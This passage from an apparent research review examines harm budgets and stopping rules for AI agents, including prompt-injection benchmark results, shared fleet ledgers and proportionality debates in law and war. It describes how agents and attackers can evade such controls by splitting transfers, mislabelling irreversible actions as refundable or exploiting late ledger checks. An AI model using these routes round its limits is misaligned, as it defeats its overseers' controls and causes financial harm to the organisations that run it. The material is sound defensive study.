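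The guarantee covers only the kinds of harm that the operator has defined. In the experiments, each episode was counted as either harmful or not, so leaking one record counted the same as leaking a thousand. The replay also assumes that the agent gets no warnings before it stops. If the agent could try again after a refusal, as in Chen's system, the old recordings would no longer show how it behaves. The guarantee also excludes harm after the handover. *CASEL* has a similar gap, because its ledger omits any harm that remains when the software intervenes in an action.

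Yu and colleagues tested CARB on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does routine tasks using tools whose output may contain malicious instructions. They used 984 episodes from each of two models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, and randomly split them into calibration and test halves 200 times. Without a stopping rule, 13.3% of Qwen2.5's test episodes and 22.5% of Qwen3's contained harm. With a 5% budget, the figures fell to 3.5% and 4.1%.

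These gains had a serious drawback, since the rule stopped about half of Qwen2.5's episodes and 99% of Qwen3's. The results are for G-CARB, the version that shows the scoring program only the records connected to the proposed action. On AgentDojo, showing it an equally large random selection of records worked about as well.

The same experiment shows why the unit of a limit matters. Yu and colleagues also tried limiting the rate of harmful steps, calculated as one harmful event divided by the number of steps in the episode. With a 10% limit, the measured rates were only 2.7% for Qwen2.5 and 4.4% for Qwen3, but 13.3% and 22.5% of episodes contained harm, the same as with no rule. A 5% limit left Qwen2.5's share of harmful episodes unchanged and lowered Qwen3's only to 15.4%.

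If an agent takes 20 steps and leaks data in one of them, only 5% of its steps are harmful. It could therefore harm someone in every episode and still satisfy a 5% limit on harmful steps. The experiment is not a clean comparison, because the step-based rule scored each proposal without its history, but this arithmetic holds regardless. A cumulative budget avoids the problem because harmless steps do not reduce the total.

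### Budgeting for the worst outcomes

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a tail-risk limit to each step of an agent's work. All steps share one budget $\mathcal{B}$. After each step, the software deducts the amount that step used, so an agent that has used $C_t$ so far has $B_t=\mathcal{B}-C_t$ left. The main experiments use a budget of 20, which the researchers chose by comparing safety and task success at several values.

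Before a step, the software generates 200 possible outputs for the proposed action and scores the cost of each. It sorts the costs from lowest to highest and takes a weighted average of the worst ones, from the 190th to the 200th:

$$\widehat{M}=\sum_{k=190}^{200}w_k\,c_{(k)}$$

Here $c_{(k)}$ is the $k$th lowest cost, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and rise with $k$. If 190 of the outputs cost 1 and ten cost 30, the ordinary average is 2.45, but $\widehat{M}$ is about 27.4. A full budget of 20 would therefore block the step, even though its average cost is well below 20.

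If $\widehat{M}$ is below the remaining budget, the agent takes the step. If the two are equal, the agent takes the step and then stops. If $\widehat{M}$ is higher, the software rejects the action and has the agent choose another. After repeated failures, for example three, the software returns a fixed safe response and ends the task.

Rules and a language model's score together determine the cost of each action. The rules assign a base cost of 0.5, 2, 6 or 12, depending on how dangerous the action appears, then multiply it if the action has features such as irreversible effects, outside recipients or personal data. Emailing someone outside the company counts as critical, with a rule-based cost of at least 12 × 1.8 × 1.8, or about 39. That is nearly twice the budget, although the language model's score also affects the final cost.

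On Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated attacks, the method reduced the success rate of malicious instructions in the user's prompt from 87.75% to 43.5% for an agent built on Llama3-70B. Across four models, the average fell from 76.89% to 45.15%. Average success on ordinary tasks without an attack did not fall: it was 63.63% with the method and 61.81% with no defence.

Pan and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method. When they replaced the tail measure with an ordinary average, attacks on the Llama3-70B agent succeeded 69.75% of the time. When they removed the budget, the rate returned to 87.75%, as expected, because nothing blocked a step. Replacing the rising weights raised the full method's rate to 50.5%. This effect is surprisingly large, because the highest weight is only about 5% larger than the lowest.

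The method takes 2.34 times as much computation as running the agent with no defence. In a test with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it flagged 37% of harmless cases as risky, though it missed only 4% of the risky ones.

Pan and colleagues' software checks an estimate of harm from 200 samples, which does not prove that harm will stay within a limit. A set of 200 samples will miss a one-in-a-thousand outcome 82% of the time. The samples also vary mainly in what the agent might produce, so they may not capture how the outside world would respond.

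Another weakness is that the software deducts only the harm that occurs, not the tail risk the agent took. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of causing a harm of 80 and otherwise causes none. In a typical sample, two of the 200 outputs would have a harm of 80, so $\widehat{M}$ would be about 15 and the software would allow the step. As long as nothing goes wrong, the budget stays at 20 and the agent can keep taking the same risk. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one harm of 80, four times the budget, is about 39%. Chen's system would deduct a reserve each time, so the agent would soon have to stop.

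### Where the value of the task comes in

Constrained reinforcement learning takes the value of a task into account by maximising reward, but it compares harm only with the limit. Suppose the limit is 200, and one policy earns a reward of 100 with an expected harm of 10, while another earns 101 with an expected harm of 190. The formula selects the second, which adds 180 units of expected harm for a 1% gain in reward. Pan and colleagues' objective has the same form, maximising task success within the tail-risk limit.

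CARB sets its threshold using risk scores and recorded harm. Yu and colleagues measured how many tasks the agent completed, but task completion does not affect where the agent stops. With a 20% budget, CARB let every Qwen2.5 episode run to the end because only 13.3% contained harm, and it would have done so even if the tasks had been worthless.

Chen's system comes closest to a proportionality test, because its toll subtracts the loss the safe default would cause. In the hospital's ransomware case, the safe default would be to record the disconnection without carrying it out, which has a far larger expected loss than disconnecting. If the loss model includes both losses, the toll is negative, the charge is zero and the disconnection goes ahead.

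With the cryptocurrency miner, the toll is positive, but the software still allows the disproportionate disconnection as long as the reserve covers it. The charges that Chen tested are also simpler than those in the theory. The refund simulator counts wrongly denied refunds as losses, so refusing everything does not look safe. But in the tests of split refunds, the reserve depends only on the amount, so a $500 refund requires a reserve of 675 whether or not the customer is owed the money.

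Cases like the miner's need a separate check, which could run alongside any of these budgets. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, proposes a contract for each level of autonomy. Each contract combines budgets with permitted tools, required evidence, duties to undo changes and checks that the agent cannot bypass.

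## Does the limit still hold when many agents act at once?

An organisation that runs many agents could give each one its own limit, but separate limits do not enforce a limit on the total. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) points out that two agents with permission for one purchase each will make two purchases. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves more generally that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. If the budget is 10 and nobody has spent anything, two agents can each see room to spend 6, and together they spend 12.

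### Fifty agents and one price alert

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated this problem with 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. As in the earlier purchasing example, the limits were $50,000 per order and $250,000 of exposure a day for the whole company. Each agent also had a limit on how often it could order.

The simulated day has 1,000 steps. In normal conditions, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order at each step. Then an alert about rising supplier prices makes buying sensible for every agent at once, and the chance rises to 5% for 50 steps. This produces about 24 orders in normal conditions and 125 during the alert. The median order is about $15,000, and each order complies with its agent's own limits.

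The budget counts only residual loss, the loss that remains after cancellations and refunds. In the simulation, the company recovers a random share $r$ of an order worth $v$, so the residual loss is $v(1-r)$. The average recovery is 75%, so the average residual loss is a quarter of the order's value.

The charge is deliberately set above this average, at the 95th percentile of the residual loss, which is the amount the loss stays below 95% of the time. Here that is $0.52v$, so a $15,000 order has a charge of $7,800, although its average loss is $3,750.

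Before an order goes out, the software checks the charge against three ledgers: one for the agent, one for its workflow and one for the owner. If the charge fits in all three, the software reserves the amount in each. Otherwise, it refuses the order. The check and the reservation happen in a single step, so two agents cannot both claim the last $7,800. The software confirms the charge when the order goes through and releases it if the agent cancels.

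About 32 orders of $15,000 fill the budget, since 32 × $7,800 is $249,600. Their total loss averages 32 × $3,750, or $120,000, which is 48% of the $250,000 tolerance. The gap between $249,600 and $120,000 is a safety margin. If the losses are independent, high and low ones largely cancel out, and the total almost never comes near $250,000.

### Caps, split orders and circuit breakers

With only per-action caps and rate limits, the fleet exceeded its tolerance in all 300 simulated runs, and its average loss was 2.4 times the tolerance. The same caps were safe for ten agents, but the average loss was 9.7 times the tolerance for 200 agents and 48 times, or about $12 million, for 1,000. With the shared budget, no run exceeded the tolerance, and the average loss stayed near 0.48 times the tolerance at every fleet size.

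An attacker can also defeat a per-action cap by splitting one large transfer into small ones. In the simulation, the caps let through a full $1.5 million transfer in pieces, and total losses reached 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared budget admitted only $459,000 of the transfer, however finely the attacker divided it, because splitting a transfer doesn't change the total charged to the budget.

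That is still a lot of stolen money. At the ordinary rate, it would use about $239,000 of the $250,000 budget and leave honest agents with almost nothing. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also limited each agent to 5% of the budget, the attacker's total fell to $200,000.

A circuit breaker, which halts the whole fleet once observed losses reach the tolerance, worked only if losses were visible immediately, in which case they ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. With a delay of 50 steps, as long as the price alert itself, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance, little better than with the caps alone, because the agents had already placed the orders by the time the losses showed up.

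### Who keeps the balance

Telling agents how much of a shared budget remains is not enough to keep them within it. Heng gave teams of AI agents a task with a limit of 20 commands for the whole team. Without enforcement, all five runs went over, using 57 to 72 commands. When the software displayed the live count, the median number of commands fell from 70 to 29, but four of the five runs still went over. When it refused the 21st command, every run stopped at exactly 20, and the teams made about as much progress on the task.

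Fixed quotas also worked in Heng's test, which allowed 14 commands for the agent that carried out the work and six for the agent that checked it. They would suit the purchasing fleet badly, because an equal share of $250,000 is $5,000 per agent. That covers the charge for an order of at most about $9,600, so no agent could place a typical $15,000 order. Sahoo combines individual and shared limits in an example with eight surveillance drones. Each drone has an irreversibility budget of 5, and the formation has a budget of 25, so the drones cannot all use their full budgets.

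A shared ledger can let agents exceed the limit if the software records charges too late. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 budget overruns by AI agents, includes a test in which three agents share 60 units and each plans a call estimated to use 31. One version of the software checks the balance before each call and records the charge afterwards. If it makes all three checks before any call finishes, it finds 60 units each time and lets all three calls start. Reserving 31 units before each call would let only one start, because two would need 62.

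Refunds can cause agents to exceed their budget in a less obvious way. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a budget for two payments is split between workers A and B. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends a payment request but gets no reply, so the software treats the payment as failed and refunds the charge. Worker B spends the refund on another payment, and then A's original payment goes through, making three in total.

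Zhu and Wang solve this by keeping the charge in place until there is proof that the payment did not happen, but lost messages can then tie up part of the budget indefinitely. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest letting old reservations expire when the budget runs low, which would be unsafe if any of the orders they cover might still go through.

### A limit on charges is not a limit on harm

Even a perfect ledger guarantees only that the charges stay within the budget. If $c_i$ is the charge for order $i$ and $L_i$ is its realised harm, the software enforces the first of these conditions, but the owner cares about the second:

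$$\sum_i c_i \le B \qquad\qquad \sum_i L_i \le B$$

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler make this distinction. The first condition holds as long as the software identifies agents correctly, keeps one consistent balance and takes charges from a trusted source. The second also requires the charges to be accurate and to allow for losses that occur together. The table shows what happens when these requirements aren't met or the owner enlarges the budget. The middle columns give calculated results for $15,000 orders, and the last column gives the simulation results.

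| Condition | Orders that fit | Average total loss | Runs over the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct charges | 32 | $120,000 | 0% |
| Charges at half the correct level | 64 | $240,000 | 32% |
| Budget doubled to $500,000 | 64 | $240,000 | 33% |
| Recovery falls to 25% during the alert | 32 | Up to $360,000 | 59% |

Halving the charges removes the safety margin. The average loss is then just below the tolerance, and about a third of runs exceed it through ordinary variation. Doubling the budget has the same effect, because it also lets twice as many orders through. Charges that are too high can stop the fleet from working, though they do not cause hidden losses. When charges were four times the correct level, the agents completed only 5% by value of the purchases they proposed. An operator would notice that quickly, but could not tell from the ledger that charges were too low.

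False descriptions did the most damage. When colluding agents labelled final transfers as refundable, the charges fell, the attackers moved $1.0 million and 77% of runs exceeded the tolerance. The limit therefore depends heavily on correct classification. In the proposed design, as in Chen's, the software classifies each action itself instead of trusting the agent's label, and it charges anything it cannot identify at the highest rate that might apply.

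In the last row of the table, the price alert that prompts the orders also makes them harder to reverse, perhaps because every buyer is trying to cancel with the same suppliers. Average recovery falls from 75% to 25%, so a $15,000 order loses $11,250 on average, compared with its charge of $7,800. If at least 18 of the 32 orders come during the alert, the average total loss exceeds $250,000, while the ledger still shows the fleet within its limit.

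The paper attributes this to a failure to account for correlated losses, but correlation alone would do much less damage. If all 32 losses rose and fell together and average recovery stayed at 75%, the total would exceed the budget only about 5% of the time. The larger problem is that the charges are based on normal conditions. Raising them during the alert helps only if the software detects the alert almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and with a delay of ten, detection made no difference.

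Percentile charges can also miss rare, large losses. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $100,000 and otherwise costs nothing. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so an agent could take it 50 times without any charge, although the total expected loss would be $200,000. If the charge were instead the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, it would be $80,000 per action, and a $250,000 budget would allow only three.

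The average loss in the worst 1% of sessions can be much larger than the 99th-percentile loss. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) simulated customer-service agents that occasionally made large, irreversible transfers. The 99th-percentile loss in one session was about $17,000, but the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions was about $166,000. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that a tail average like this has better mathematical properties, and say that their design could use one.

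The ledger must also count the actions being limited. In an earlier version of Heng's experiment, the budget software made no difference because it counted entries in the task's own records, while the relevant limit was on shell commands. Teams issued between 22 and 67 shell commands against a limit of 20.

### How often do losses come together?

To test whether agents act alike, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. In τ-bench, they treated repeated runs of the same task as a small fleet. The task largely determined which external actions, such as paying or deleting, the agents took. In AgentDojo, they compared runs in which agents had different tasks but encountered the same malicious instruction. On average, an instruction produced the same external action in 84% of runs, and the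 lowest figure was 48%.

The first result is unsurprising, since two competent agents given the same refund request should both issue the refund. The second is better evidence that one bad input can affect a whole fleet. Neither result shows how often real fleets encounter a shared trigger, or whether recovery gets worse when they do. In the simulation, worsening recovery caused the failures in 59% of runs.

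Using models from several companies may not help much. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured how similar their decisions were after removing each model's response to mispricing. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of what remains for one agent and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between agents, the variance of the average over $N$ agents is

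$$\frac{(1-\bar\rho)\sigma^2}{N}+\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

Only the first term shrinks as the fleet grows, so the second sets a floor. In the experiment, that floor was about half the variance of a single model. More capable models were more alike, but sharing a provider made no significant difference to how alike models were.

In a simulated market, models that behaved similarly moved prices closer to the asset's true value when their information was accurate. But when every model read the same false commentary, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The experiment used a single asset and models that are now several generations old, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other settings.

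Nagaraj and Lee estimate how correlation between agents changes the reserve a fleet needs to cover its losses in all but the worst 1% of cases. A fleet of 256 independent agents needed $153 per agent, or about $39,000 in total, while a fleet of 256 agents built on the same model needed $782 per agent, or about $200,000. The paper does not calibrate these numbers to real fleets, but they illustrate how a budget sized for independent agents could be several times too small.

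Harm can also spread from one agent to another, for example when a compromised agent passes on a malicious message. Nagaraj and Lee multiply the average number of agents that each agent can reach by the chance that harm spreads along each link. If each agent can reach four others and the chance is 20%, the result is 0.8 and an outbreak normally stays small. At 40% the result is 1.6, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 64% of a large fleet. Dividing the fleet into isolated groups limits the damage from one starting point, but not from an attacker who can start in every group.

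There is still little evidence from real losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, rates the risk that one cause will produce losses for many customers at once as low or manageable for now, but predicts that it will grow quickly as companies come to depend on a few model providers. The Bank of England has warned that autonomous AI systems could amplify market volatility, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

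### The cost in useful work

In the purchasing simulation, the $250,000 budget allowed all routine orders before the price alert but only 14% of those during it. Once the budget ran out, even routine orders had to wait until it was replenished. Half that budget still allowed 93% of routine orders, so a tight limit mostly blocks orders placed during the alert.

Counting orders at their residual loss instead of their full price also allowed more useful work. With a mix of refundable and final purchases, agents could spend 1.8 times as much as under a shared cap on full price. The advantage fell to 1.2 times when the types of purchase were more alike.

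Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested two ways to keep work going. When one workflow was using up the whole budget, limiting it to 60% let another workflow complete 89% of its work, up from 48%. Letting a person approve up to 50 extra orders per period restored 93% of orders after the alert, but added $75,000 of exposure on top of the ordinary budget.

The budget goes to whichever requests arrive first. If a hospital ran one agent per department and ransomware reached all of them at once, the first few disconnections could use up the shared budget while the departments with the most vulnerable patients waited. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design would give low-value requests lower priority as the budget ran down, but they did not test this in their experiments. Someone would also first have to put a value on each request.

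## Can proportionality be written as a number in advance?

A budget of 200 user-hours gave the wrong answer for both the miner and the ransomware because it took no account of what each disconnection would achieve. A more sophisticated number could include the benefit. If $H$ is the expected harm of an action and $A$ is its expected advantage, the operator could choose a rate $k$ in advance and permit the action only if

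$$H \le kA$$

This works well when harm and advantage are of the same kind. In the ransomware case, the disconnection is expected to prevent twenty times the harm it causes, so any rate of 0.05 or more permits it. McMahan holds that harm to people who are not liable must prevent substantially greater harm, so on his view the rate should be well below 1.

The miner case is harder, because setting $k$ would mean deciding how much risk to patients a given gain in server speed is worth. Military planners have the same difficulty when they compare civilian deaths with military advantage. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a public policy researcher who has run experiments on such judgements, calls the missing rate a coefficient and says in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that "nobody can actually say what this number should be."

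### The case against a number

Legal advisers do not even agree on how to word the test. Wright (2012), in *'Excessive' ambiguity*, recalls a 2007 training course he attended as a US Army lawyer before deploying to Iraq. He asked a panel whether there was any consensus on what counts as "excessive" harm. The answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was "unreasonable". After reviewing commentaries, scholarship and court decisions, Wright concludes that excessiveness cannot be defined and instead proposes a seven-step procedure for planning attacks.

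What belongs in $A$ is also disputed. Wright notes that US policy counts advantages that arise later or from related attacks, while the Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I disregards those that would appear only in the long term. Two lawyers could therefore assign different values to $A$ for the same strike, even before choosing a rate.

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that AI systems that advise commanders may reduce proportionality to a calculation and displace the legal and ethical judgement it requires. One example is the US military's non-combatant cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed higher approval. Dorsey fears that software will strengthen the illusion of precision and lead commanders to approve unlawful attacks that the algorithm justifies. Harm budgets carry a similar risk, because a charge of 62.5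 user-hours looks exact even if someone guessed how many staff would lose service.

A number can also act as an anchor, a figure that pulls later estimates towards it even when it is irrelevant. If the hospital's limit is 200 user-hours, a manager may see a request for 210 as slightly too high and one for 190 as fine, regardless of what either disconnection would achieve. *Anchoring Legal Standards* reports experiments in which participants interpreted vague legal standards after seeing anchors. The results suggest that anchors can change what people think a rule requires, in fields such as tort and copyright law and even among experienced lawyers.

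Some philosophers object that harm and advantage may share no scale. The US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia compared weighing them to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, proposed a test for such cases. Suppose the hospital's managers think that exposing 40 patient records is neither better nor worse than losing 50 user-hours of service. If the two were equally bad, exposing only 39 records would be better than losing the 50 user-hours. If the managers still do not think it better, the original two options are not equally bad, and Raz calls them incommensurable.

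A single rate cannot represent the managers' hesitation, because it always implies an exact break-even point at which the slightest improvement would settle the choice. But they might be hesitating only because they have not worked out what they think.

### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy argues that weighing does not require exact measurement. He grades the interference with one principle, and the importance of satisfying a competing one, as light, moderate or serious, and gives these grades the values 1, 2 and 4. His weight formula is

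$$W_{i,j}=\frac{I_i\,W_i\,R_i}{I_j\,W_j\,R_j}$$

Here $I_i$ is the grade of the interference with principle $i$, and $I_j$ is the importance of satisfying principle $j$. $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the weights of the two principles apart from the case at hand. $R_i$ and $R_j$ represent how reliable the factual assumptions are: 1 if they are certain, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false. A result above 1 means the interference is disproportionate, and a result below 1 means it is justified. A result of 1 is a stalemate, which Alexy leaves to the legislature's discretion.

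One of Alexy's examples is a German rule that required health warnings on tobacco products. He grades the interference with the producers' freedom to do business as light and the health risks of smoking as serious. If the abstract weights are equal and the facts certain, the result is 1/4, so the rule is justified.

The formula also gives different answers in the hospital's two cases, again with equal abstract weights. In the ransomware case, disconnecting the network would cause a light and certain clerical outage, while the threat to the clinical systems is serious but only plausible. The result is 1/(4 × ½), or 0.5, so the agent should disconnect the network. In the miner case, shutting down the server would create a serious but only plausible risk to intensive-care patients, in return for a light and certain gain in server speed. The result is (4 × ½)/1, or 2, so the agent should leave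 the server running until staff can make other arrangements for the records.

Critics, including the legal scholars Stavros Tsakyrakis and Grégoire Webber, reply that this kind of balancing presents moral choices as if they were measurements. Someone has to decide that a clerical outage is "light", and that decision does most of the work. The values attached to the grades matter too. Suppose an action would cause a moderate harm that is certain, in order to prevent a serious harm that is only plausible:

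| Values for light, moderate and serious | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.33 | Disproportionate |
| 1, 2, 4 | 1 | Stalemate |
| 1, 3, 9 | 0.67 | Justified |

The three scales rank the grades in the same order but produce three different verdicts, and the facts of the case don't determine which scale is right.

Alexy accepts that the grades are judgements and that people must defend them with arguments. He thinks the formula is useful because it shows which judgements a decision depends on. Only part of the formula can therefore be fixed in advance. The hospital could choose the values 1, 2 and 4 on the first of the month, but someone would still have to grade each disconnection when it came up.

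### Trade-offs that nobody writes down

Decisions about proportionality imply a rate even if nobody has chosen one. Permitting an action implies that $k$ is at least $H/A$, and refusing it as disproportionate implies that $k$ is lower than $H/A$. Suppose one hospital manager lets the agent cause a loss of 400 user-hours to prevent a loss of 1,000, which implies a rate of at least 0.4. Another manager later refuses to let it cause a loss of 300 user-hours to prevent a loss of 1,000, which implies a rate below 0.3. No single rate fits both decisions, but people are unlikely to notice this unless the figures are written down.

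The managers might have had a good reason. Perhaps the second outage would have closed the pharmacy, which a total in user-hours does not measure. In that case the written rate is still useful, because the hospital can learn from the conflict that its unit leaves out something important.

Language models can also have implicit exchange rates between different goods. *Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred these rates from the choices that models made. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Newer models may not share this ranking. A company would have to defend such a ranking if it wrote it into a policy, but it may deploy a model that has the same ranking without knowing it.

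### Asking experts for the number

If experts roughly agreed on the acceptable level of harm, an operator could adopt their figure. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they do. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the US public.

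*The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), a Hebrew report on the same experiment, describes the two scenarios. In both, a country fighting off an unjust invasion has one day to attack a target near a densely populated area. In one, the target is the enemy's general headquarters, whose destruction would have considerable strategic value. In the other, it is a fairly small air base of tactical value. The researchers told participants that no attack causing less harm would achieve the same advantage, so that their answers would concern proportionality and not necessity.

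Participants who considered the target legitimate could answer that the attack was permissible only if it put no civilians at risk, permissible even with almost any number of civilian deaths, or permissible up to a number of deaths they specified. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer. The table shows the numbers they gave.

| Target and group | People who gave a number | Median | Middle half of answers |
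|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters: academics | 66 | 125 | 50 to 500 |
| Headquarters: officers | 99 | 50 | 30 to 200 |
| Headquarters: public | 196 | 47.5 | 10 to 100 |
| Air base: academics | 69 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Air base: officers | 99 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Air base: public | 160 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

The academics' limits for the headquarters differed by a factor of ten, even without the highest and lowest quarters of the answers. A few very large answers raised the officers' average for the headquarters to 11,448 deaths, although their median was 50.

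Statman and colleagues treated a group as reasonably consistent if the gap between its lower and upper quartiles was no larger than its median. No group met this standard. For the headquarters, academics from outside the United States came closest, with a gap 1.15 times the median, and American officers were furthest away, at 5.43 times. American academics and officers also tended to accept more deaths than their foreign counterparts. Neither the academics' field nor the officers' combat experience made a significant difference.

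The experts did understand the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. The public's answers did not vary significantly with the target's value.

The researchers also tested for biases by varying the order of the scenarios, describing the attack as either planned or already carried out, and telling some participants that it would kill, or had killed, 30 civilians. They found no effect on the officers. They found weak evidence that the order influenced the academics and that members of the public allowed more deaths when told the attack had already taken place. Statman and colleagues write that the figure of 30 influenced both the academics and the public, but their statistical appendix does not mark either effect as significant. The experiment therefore adds little to the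 evidence on anchoring.

Its evidence of disagreement is stronger but still limited. Only 66 of the 289 academics gave a number for the headquarters, and they may be unusual. People who name very different maximums can also agree about most actual attacks. For example, at least three-quarters of the academics and officers who gave numbers would permit a strike on the headquarters that would kill ten civilians.

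### Facts and politics in legal judgements

Commanders and judges usually have to approve or reject a particular plan rather than name a maximum. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016) gave 331 Israeli lawyers and legal academics a task closer to that decision. Each read one of 16 versions of a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. The versions combined four goals with four levels of risk to people's rights, including the risk to bystanders.

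Some facts changed the verdicts in the expected direction. Lawyers were 20 percentage points more likely to call the plan proportionate if it was meant to prevent an attack rather than punish a past one. Moving the target from a city to a non-urban area raised approval by about 24 points. But increasing the severity of the attack to be prevented had no detectable effect, which is worrying because the severity of the harm prevented is central to proportionality. The researchers caution that the wording or the sample size might explain this result.

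Judgments varied widely with political views. With the other factors held at their average values, hawks judged the plan proportionate 91% of the time, centrists 78% and doves 52%. The researchers could not assign political views at random, so this is a correlation. Hawks and doves responded to the facts in much the same way but started from different positions, which in terms of the rate means that they had different values of $k$.

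Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues take the similar responses to facts as a sign that the lack of a common scale is less of a problem in practice than critics fear. That inference is reasonable for comparing two versions of the same plan. But the similar responses do not show where the line between acceptable and excessive harm should be, which is where the political groups differed.

A more structured test can make decisions stricter without making them more consistent. When a plan had to pass all four stages, from legitimate aim to balancing, approval fell from about three-quarters to roughly half, but verdicts did not become more responsive to the facts or less dependent on politics.

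### How language models weigh harm

Language models are good at applying stated rules. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated an experiment in which judges had followed the law in only 52% of cases, and found that a language model reached the legally correct outcome in every case. But deciding how much harm an aim can justify is a different task from following a settled rule, so this result doesn't show that a model would make that decision more consistently than people do.

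Some tests do not distinguish between reciting the proportionality rule and applying it. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark for military uses of AI, includes a question about an attack on an important target that would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

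Models do less well when they have to do the balancing. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested models' legal reasoning on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with other language models as graders. The models repeatedly gave shallow proportionality analyses that missed the court's practical reasoning. In a case about limits on printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners, for instance, the court gave weight to how much work it would take staff to check large amounts of paper for hidden messages.

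Models resemble the human experts in agreeing more on easy cases than on hard ones. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), they closely matched human choices when one patient had the stronger claim in every respect. When each patient had the stronger claim in some respects, the models often disagreed with most people. They often did not let one consideration outweigh another, for example when comparing a patient's dependent children with a criminal record, even where people did.

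Their judgements can also shift for irrelevant reasons. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' economic trade-offs changed with how the researchers presented the options. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and scored how much civilian harm the models tolerated. The average score rose from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 later. It also ranged from 17.6 for Gemini to 28.4 for Llama.

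These three models are well behind current ones, so their scores may be out of date. The drift still illustrates an advantage of a written limit, which stays the same during a crisis unless someone changes it. None of these studies collected models' judgments of the highest acceptable number of deaths in Statman and colleagues' scenarios, so they do not show whether models would agree with each other more than the experts did.

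### What the disagreement counts against

The disagreement among experts is a serious problem for unaided judgement. Suppose a strike on the headquarters would kill 100 civilians. An officer at the lower quartile, with a limit of 30, would reject it, while one at the upper quartile, with a limit of 200, would approve it. The civilians' protection would then depend on which officer was on duty, a variation that a fixed number removes.

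But the number could be wrong, and then every officer would make the same mistake. The experiment doesn't give an operator a good way to find the right number, because the answer depends heavily on whom the operator asks. The median limit for the headquarters was 125 among academics and 50 among officers. Even if a group agreed, its members could all be wrong.

Part of the disagreement may be about the facts. In a reply published with the 2019 report, the law professor Mordechai Kremnitzer, who co-wrote the earlier study of lawyers, suggests that participants differed in their estimates of the military advantage, which the scenarios described only in words. He recommends expressing the advantage as lives saved wherever possible, so that harm and advantage are measured in the same unit. He also wants planners to ask what loss of their own civilians they would accept as justified if the enemy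 stood to gain a similar advantage. Both proposals would make a rate easier to apply, but people with different moral views would still choose different rates.

One compromise is to set two rates instead of one. The hospital might let its agent act alone when the expected harm is at most a tenth of the harm prevented, forbid any action whose harm exceeds the harm prevented, and send everything in between to a manager. This fits the work of Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, who found that experts agree about extreme cases and suggest that the drafters of the Geneva rules may have had only such cases in mind when they banned "excessive" harm. The compromise also allows for Raz's objection, because the hospital no longer needs an exact break-even point. But managers would get the cases on which human judgement is least reliable.

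Amichai Cohen, a specialist in international law who also replied to the report, would judge the process instead, requiring commanders to gather information about civilians, plan to reduce the harm, give warnings where possible and investigate afterwards. According to Cohen, international courts have never convicted anyone solely for causing excessive harm. In the few convictions for disproportionate attacks, the accused had also failed to take precautions. An operator can check most of these steps in an agent's records, though a careful process can still end in a disproportionate action.

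*In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding rather than on rules or outcomes. That approach could influence how armies choose and train officers, but it gives an operator little to write into an agent's instructions.

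Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan would keep the proportionality rule for clear cases and rely more on necessity in the rest. Necessity requires an attacker to keep civilian harm to the minimum needed, so the attacker has to look for a less harmful method even when nobody can say whether the remaining harm would be excessive. They add that researchers still need to test whether people apply this requirement properly.

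## Does an unspent budget permit harm that could have been avoided?

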